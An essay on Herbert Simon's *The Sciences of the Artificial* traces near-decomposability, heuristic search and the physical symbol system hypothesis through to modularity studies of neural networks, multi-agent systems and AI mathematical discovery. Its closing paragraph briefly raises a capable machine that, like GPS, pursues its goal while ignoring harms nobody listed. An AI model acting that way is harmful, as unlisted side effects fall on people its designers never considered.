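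In 2003 Philip Agre, a scholar of computing and institutions, criticized Simon's view of complexity on historical grounds. He connected it with the large, planned organizations of mid-century America, which Simon had studied, and contrasted it with the later enthusiasm for self-organization. The origin of an idea doesn't make it false, and Simon's definition of hierarchy doesn't require anyone to be in charge. But Agre's criticism is a good reason to measure whether a system is hierarchic instead of assuming it is.

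### Modular design

Designers can make a system nearly decomposable on purpose. In 1972 the software engineer David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a program that produces an index into modules (separately written parts). The obvious way was to have one module for each processing step. Parnas instead gave each module one design decision to hide from the others, such as how the program stores lines of text. Changing the storage method would mean rewriting every module in the first version, but only one in the second.

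In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who drew on Simon, explained why semi-independent parts can be economically valuable. Suppose a product has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to raise or lower the product's value by 1. If the parts are inseparable, the firm must accept both redesigns or neither, and gains 0.5 on average. If they are separate, it can keep each success and discard each failure, and gains 1 on average. But the firm has to settle the rules for how the parts fit together in advance, and a bad rule is expensive to change later.

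### Can people understand a neural network part by part?

Nobody divides a neural network into modules like Parnas's before training it. If training still produces nearly decomposable networks, people might be able to understand them one part at a time. In *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025) doubt that engineering by decomposition suits intelligent systems, because they see intelligence as a property of a system's interaction with its surroundings. Their argument is conceptual, but other researchers have taken measurements.

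*Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) defines a group of neurons as one with dense connections inside and sparse connections outside. A perfectly modular network would therefore have a weight matrix with blocks along the diagonal, a direct counterpart to Simon's matrix. Most experiments instead test whether disabling some neurons damages one ability and spares others, which is easier to observe.

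The best evidence for this kind of modularity comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave six language models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, which let them estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer. Of the 0.1 percent of neurons most important to each task, tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 percent on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0 percent. Disrupting one task's most important neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9 percent on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

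An effect of 2.5 percent is close to Simon's "weak, but not negligible". But the experiment shows which neurons the tasks depend on most, not how strongly the groups influence each other while the model runs. It also doesn't show what the other 99.9 percent of neurons do.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, got a less encouraging result from three older models in the Llama family. They identified the components associated with particular skills and trained only those further. This changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size did, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the components worked best. The two results are compatible, because a model can rely on certain neurons for a skill it already has even if training other neurons can also improve that skill.

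Researchers may also miss modules by looking for them in individual neurons. Suppose a network stores two quantities, *x* and *y*, by setting one neuron to *x* + *y* and another to *x* − *y*. Disabling either neuron damages both quantities. But half the sum of the two neurons is *x*, and half their difference is *y*, so someone who works with those combinations can remove one quantity and leave the other intact. (The heat-flow example works in the same way, since the fast and slow changes separate cleanly only in the differences and averages, not in single cubicles.)

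Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for combinations of neurons that separate one function from another in small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They scored how selectively they could damage either of two unrelated tasks. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they disabled individual neurons and 0.47 when they disabled the best combinations. They found similar separations between grammar and meaning in language models, but there they tested which sentences the model represented as similar and didn't disable anything. The method requires researchers to name the two functions they want to separate, so it can't produce a list of parts for a network nobody understands yet.

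Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to produce such a list. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and grouped neurons that often mattered together. They tested each group on new prompts by removing it, and by keeping it while removing almost everything else in the same layers. One group of six neurons makes the model continue the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When the researchers removed all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four that matter for many kinds of prompt, the model still made nearly the same predictions as usual. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

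Groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of prompts, compared with 3 percent for random groups. They could do so for twelve or more layers on 3.3 percent of prompts. Most of the groups found concern grammar, stock phrases and formatting, though Shilov and colleagues point out that the method may have overlooked many others.

Whether a neural network can be decomposed may also depend on what it does. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, split classifiers into smaller components and checked whether these still gave the original answers in borderline cases, where a small change to the input can change the answer. The language models mostly passed, but the image models often failed.

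Developers can force training to produce separable parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights, up to 999 in 1,000, are zero. For simple programming tasks, these models needed circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one model, the circuit for closing a quotation used only nine connections, but its main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network.

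Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would confuse the model. As Simon would have expected, they learned something about the whole model by understanding one part. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, finding that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an explanation, unlike in ordinary models. But weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. For now, developers who want a network that people can understand part by part have to give up much of its ability.

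### Teams of AI agents

Developers now often divide a job among several AI agents, language models that act on their own over many steps. The closest match to Hora's workshop is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps has less than a 1 in 10⁴³⁴ chance of getting a million steps right, so it is in Tempus's position with far worse odds. The researchers split the task into the smallest possible steps, gave each to a separate call to a model, corrected errors at each step, and threw out answers whose form suggested a mistake. The system completed the task without an error. Unlike Hora's subassemblies, a finished step can be wrong, so checking is as important as splitting. The method also needs a task that someone knows how to split into steps that pass little information to each other.

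*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on tasks that differed in how easily they could be divided. Teams did up to 80.8 percent better where the work could proceed in parallel, but 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. This is the most direct support for applying Simon's idea to agents, because it shows that dividing the work helps when the task can be divided into semi-independent parts and hurts when it can't.

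*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) estimates how much work can be divided into semi-independent parts. It classifies tasks from two collections by whether new information can force someone to take back an earlier conclusion. In between 42 and 74 percent of the tasks it can't, so workers can get the right result without waiting for each other. The paper calculates that organizations could avoid 24 to 57 percent of their coordination costs, assuming they now coordinate every task equally, which few real organizations do. It also recommends arranging AI agents according to how tasks depend on each other instead of copying a management chart, but its estimates come from classifying tasks, not from running teams.

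In *Artificial Organisations* (2026), Waites cites the watchmakers and near-decomposability. He built a system in which one agent writes a document, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent of reviewed drafts as fabricated, and successful projects took 4.3 rounds of revision on average. Simon's theory is only an analogy here. Waites keeps the sources from the third agent to get an independent opinion, not because the agents' work is nearly separate, and he says his observations are not controlled experiments. Without a comparison to a single agent that checks its own drafts, the study can't show how much the division of labor contributed.

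## Search as an account of design and of intelligence

When a job is split into semi-independent parts, each part still needs a solution. Simon held that people and machines find solutions by heuristic search, using rules of thumb and signs of progress to explore the possibilities selectively. He used heuristic search to explain both design and thinking.

Simon defines design very broadly. In his view, anyone who "devises courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones" is designing (p. 111 in the 1996 edition, p. 55 in the 1969 edition). This includes a doctor who prescribes a treatment and a manager who draws up a sales plan.

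Simon complained that universities had nearly stopped teaching design. Engineering schools had turned into schools of physics and mathematics, and medical schools into schools of biology. He blamed the pursuit of academic respectability, which design lacked because most of what people knew about it was informal and resembled a cookbook. He wanted a design curriculum as rigorous as the natural sciences. In the 1981 preface, he wrote that a science of design and a science of the artificial "stand or fall together".

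### The General Problem Solver

His main evidence that design could be taught rigorously was a computer program. Simon, Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. It works by means-ends analysis:

1. Describe the present state and the desired state in the same terms.
2. Compare them and pick one difference to work on.
3. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind, in a table that the programmers have supplied.
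4. If something prevents the action, treat the obstacle as a new difference and return to step 3.
5. After each action, compare the new state with the goal. If a line of attack makes no progress, back up to an earlier state and try another action.

In an example from the early papers on GPS, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, which a repair shop can supply, but the shop doesn't know he needs one, so he looks for a telephone. Holme and Tsvetkova reproduce part of the program's flow chart, which has only three types of goal: transform one object into another, apply an operation to an object, and reduce a difference between two objects. Each type can set up goals of the other types, which lets the program build a chain of subgoals like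 the father's.

Simon admits in chapter 5 that this works smoothly only if each action changes one difference and leaves the others alone, like the dials of the clicking safe. The Sussman anomaly, a standard puzzle from AI research in the 1970s, shows what happens otherwise. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If a program starts with the goal of getting A onto B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up at the bottom. The solution takes three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B), but the program has to interrupt its work on one difference to deal with the other in order to find it.

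Because real actions have side effects of this kind, Simon concludes that a designer has to search among combinations of steps rather than just assemble a solution from steps that each look right. Even a promising beginning may not lead to a solution.

### Generating and testing

Means-ends analysis is one way of organizing a more general cycle, in which a generator proposes candidates and a test accepts or rejects them. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) use this cycle to answer a puzzle from Plato, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something he doesn't know, or recognize it when he finds it. They argue that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. A chess player knows exactly how to recognize checkmate but has no procedure that produces only winning moves, so he generates moves and evaluates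 them with rough, often mistaken measures.

In the book, Simon adds that a designer can choose how to divide the work between the generator and the test. Suppose the problem is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are 92 solutions. If the generator puts queens on any eight squares, there are about 4.4 billion candidates, and one in 48 million is a solution. If it only proposes arrangements with one queen in each row and each column, there are 40,320 candidates, and one in 438 is a solution. The test then only has to check diagonals, because the generator never puts two queens in the same row or column.

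Usually a candidate only has to be good enough to pass the test, and the search stops when one is found, which Simon called satisficing. But someone has to supply the test, and critics of his account of design concentrated on that need.

### Problems that arrive without a statement

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, argued that social planners face "wicked problems", which have no settled formulation. Poverty, for example, may be a matter of low incomes, bad schools, poor health or a weak regional economy, and each description implies a remedy. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, because nothing in the problem shows that the planner has finished. He stops when he runs out of time, money or patience, or decides that the result is good enough. This resembles satisficing, except that Simon's satisficer stops because an option meets his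 standards, and the planner may have no agreed standards.

Simon published a partial answer the same year. He argued that even chess is less well structured than it looks, and that an architect turns a vague commission into a series of manageable problems by recalling further requirements as he works. His account explains how a designer can make progress on a vague problem, but not how he should choose between rival descriptions of it.

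In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Donald Schoen (1983; usually spelled Schön) objected mainly to that choice. He criticized a view of the professions in which basic science yields applied science, and applied science yields problem-solving techniques for practitioners to apply. Simon had complained about much the same ranking of knowledge. But Schoen thought a science of design would still start too late, after somebody had turned a confusing situation into a problem with stated ends. Engineers know how to build a road once they know which road to build, but they can't use their techniques to decide whether to clear a neighborhood for it.

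*The Design Process*, an essay on design theory, likewise calls Simon's strategy "radically incomplete". It describes his designer as choosing the best available means to purposes expressed in a utility function. This description fits the optimization method at the start of chapter 5 better than the satisficing that Simon recommends for most real problems. But the charge that he neglects how designers frame problems doesn't depend on that description, and it is a fair criticism of the 1969 edition.

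The criticism is less fair to the 1981 edition, which added chapter 6, on social planning. In 1948 Simon helped set up the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, and he recalls that its founders had about six conceptions of its job, such as screening shopping lists, acting as an investment bank and promoting European cooperation. Each would have produced a different organization. He thought a description that everyone could understand and act on mattered more than the correct one. Choosing such a description is problem setting in Schoen's sense, and Simon's chapter appeared two years before Schoen's book.

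The chapter also has advice on choosing objectives. Simon credits the success of the Moon landing partly to its single, easily checked goal, which one new agency pursued in a cooperative environment. He admires the framers of the US Constitution for limiting their aims and for designing institutions for people as they were, without trying to improve them. The two cases support him only in part, because Americans still disagree about what the Constitution was meant to achieve and so can't check its success as easily as that of the Moon landing.

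Under the heading "Who is the client?", Simon asks whom a designer serves when his work affects people who didn't hire him. He points out that members of a society will use any plan for their own ends, so they aren't passive material. In 1969 (p. 75) he had already suggested that city planning might be a creative activity for many citizens. By 1981 he was also willing to give up final goals. He compares long-term planning to painting in oils, where each patch of color suggests what to do next. A plan leaves the next generation a new starting point, and Simon thought planners should leave that generation as many options as possible.

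Chapter 6 is therefore an answer to the charge that Simon overlooked how people set problems. But in it he gives sensible advice and examples, the kind of informal knowledge he had wanted to replace in chapter 5. GPS solved problems only after programmers had framed them, and Simon never offered a comparable procedure for the framing.

Design researchers took more from chapter 5. Huppatz (2015) writes in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'* that the book appealed to theorists who wanted design to have scientific status and the broadest possible definition of a designer. The definition has lasted better than Simon's science of design, spreading far beyond engineering, while many researchers follow Schoen in studying how designers reinterpret a problem as they work on it.

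### Physical symbol systems

Simon also considered search the basis of intelligence. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. Processes in the machine create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. If an expression designates a process, the system can interpret the expression by carrying out that process.

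Their hypothesis, which Simon carried into later editions of the book, is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The claim has two halves:

- Sufficiency: people can organize any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence.
- Necessity: anything that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

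The evidence for sufficiency was a growing collection of programs that handled puzzles, games, scheduling and some language. Chess programs, for example, had advanced in ten or fifteen years from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that reproduced the steps. Newell and Simon also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete.

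Neither half of the hypothesis had strong support. Each program did only one kind of task, which falls short of general intelligence. The psychological evidence concerned a single species, mostly working on problems suited to step-by-step reasoning. The lack of rival hypotheses showed only that psychologists hadn't thought of one yet. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which remains useful although many diseases have other causes. But a claim of necessity is false if it has any exceptions. They did accept that their hypothesis was empirical and could be false.

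### The forecasts

Simon's confidence also shows in his predictions. In 1958 he and Newell made four forecasts for the next ten years, and in 1965 he made another on his own.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1968 | The program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
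| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | 1968 | Not by 1968; critics still disagree about later music |
| Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | 1968 | True of research on problem solving by the 1970s, never of psychology as a whole |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not achieved by 1985, and still not for all work in 2026 |

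The chess and mathematics forecasts came true almost thirty years late. In 1976 Newell and Simon attributed the pace of progress mainly to modest research funding. Money mattered, but the largest sums eventually went to neural networks, which work quite differently from GPS. Deep Blue wasn't much like Simon's model of a chess player either. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Simon thought a person might need to examine fewer than a hundred in all.

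### Dreyfus, Brooks and Sutton

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 on that human skill doesn't consist of facts and rules. In his view, experienced drivers and chess players see what matters in a situation because they have a body, a culture and long practice, and writing this ability down as rules would require further rules about when to apply them. Simon replied that intuition is recognition, and that a chess master knows some 50,000 familiar patterns, each of which brings suitable moves to mind. Neural networks have since learned to recognize faces and speech from examples, without anyone stating the rules. Their success supports Dreyfus's view of the limits of handwritten rules but weakens his doubts about what computers could do.

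Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued around 1990 that robots don't need an internal model of the world because they can look at the world itself. His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered through offices collecting soda cans and kept no information for longer than three seconds. Herbert resembles Simon's ant, but Brooks used such robots as evidence against the need for symbols. They showed that useful behavior can arise without a central plan. They don't refute a hypothesis about general intelligence, though, because collecting cans falls far short of it.

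In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that building human knowledge into programs helps at first and then holds them back. The methods that won in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision were search and learning, which are general and improve with more computing power. This is a serious objection to Simon's practice of copying the steps people report, and to the expert systems that Holme and Tsvetkova count as the main legacy of his kind of AI. Sutton still favors search, but he rejects relying on people to supply the rules that guide it.

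### Are neural networks symbol systems?

Nobody gives a neural network a table of symbols and rules, so a network that shows general intelligence seems to be a counterexample to the claim that such intelligence requires a symbol system.

One reply is that the network's weights are symbols too. In 1993, Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera argued for a broad reading on which even Brooks's robots counted as symbol systems. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau thought this reading made the idea trivial. As the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* reports, they pointed out that if any signal is a symbol, sufficiency is "a given". The hypothesis then means only that intelligence can run on a digital computer. Newell and Simon can't adopt this weaker reading, because they wrote in 1976 that their hypothesis was about how intelligent systems are built and went far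 beyond general claims about what computers can compute.

Their own definition is the better test. A language model reads and writes discrete pieces of text that don't change once written. Some of this text designates processes, such as an instruction the model follows or a program it writes and runs. Even inside the network, the pattern for Texas that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude behaved somewhat like a symbol, since the answer changed when they replaced it.

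But the definition also requires, among other things, that the system have expressions that designate every process it can perform, and a network has none for most of its internal arithmetic. A network therefore fails the definition on its own, though it comes much closer when it works with written text and a computer. Current models do much of their hardest work by writing out intermediate steps, which suggests that general intelligence benefits from using symbols. Newell and Simon made the stronger claim that an intelligent system must itself be a symbol system.

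### Programs that make discoveries

Simon proposed a stricter test for one kind of intelligence. With Pat Langley and others he had built BACON, a program that looks for laws in data. When two quantities rise together it examines their ratio, and when one rises as the other falls it examines their product. Given the planets' distances from the Sun (*D*) and the lengths of their years (*P*), both measured relative to the Earth's, it can proceed like this:

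| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and its orbital period (*P*) rise together, so the program BACON tries their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. Because *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, BACON multiplies these two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law. Kepler took years to find it, but BACON's programmers had given the program the right two quantities and clean data, and they knew there was a law to find.

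On page 108 of the 1996 edition, Simon says that a discovery program should find something new to the world. He thought no program had yet done this, though he credits DENDRAL, which works out the structure of molecules, and MECHEM, which proposes the steps of chemical reactions, with results that chemists published. He dated the preface January 1, 1996. That autumn, the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture by deriving new equations from old ones for about eight days, which fits Simon's account of search well.

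AI systems have now passed the test many times, so Simon was right that a machine could make important discoveries. For example, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis.

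Simon also had a theory of how a machine would prove theorems, which a correct proof can't confirm. As he argued in chapter 1, success at a task shows little about the inside of the system that performs it. In the 1976 paper, a system solves problems by generating expressions and changing them step by step until one is a solution. A language model that drafts and revises a proof does this in the text it writes, but how it chooses the next step comes from training. Nobody wrote that method as a list of rules of thumb, and no one can yet fully extract it from the network.

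Systems that combine a language model with an explicit search are closer to Simon's account. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 takes. On two sets of problems, its developers got worse results when they either removed the repeated selection or used only a smaller language model, so the search and the learned generator both contributed. Like the better generator in the eight queens example, the language model proposes fewer hopeless candidates, but it learned what to avoid instead of getting a rule from a programmer.

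These systems also depend heavily on the test. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes an attempt at 700 problems listed as open, in which a language model checked proofs written in ordinary language before human experts did. The researchers resolved 13 of the problems. The AI produced apparently new solutions to five and found existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. Proof-checking software such as Lean is a much stricter test, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Planners have no comparable test for a solution to poverty or the design of a playground, so progress in mathematics doesn't show that generate-and-test will work as well on wicked problems.

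The book contains almost nothing about dangers from thinking machines. Simon's worries about technology in chapter 6 concern what people do with it. The most relevant passage is his warning about side effects. GPS works only on the differences it has been programmed to look for, so it would ignore any harm that nobody had listed. Simon treated this as a reason to search further, and didn't discuss what might happen if a much more capable machine had the same defect.
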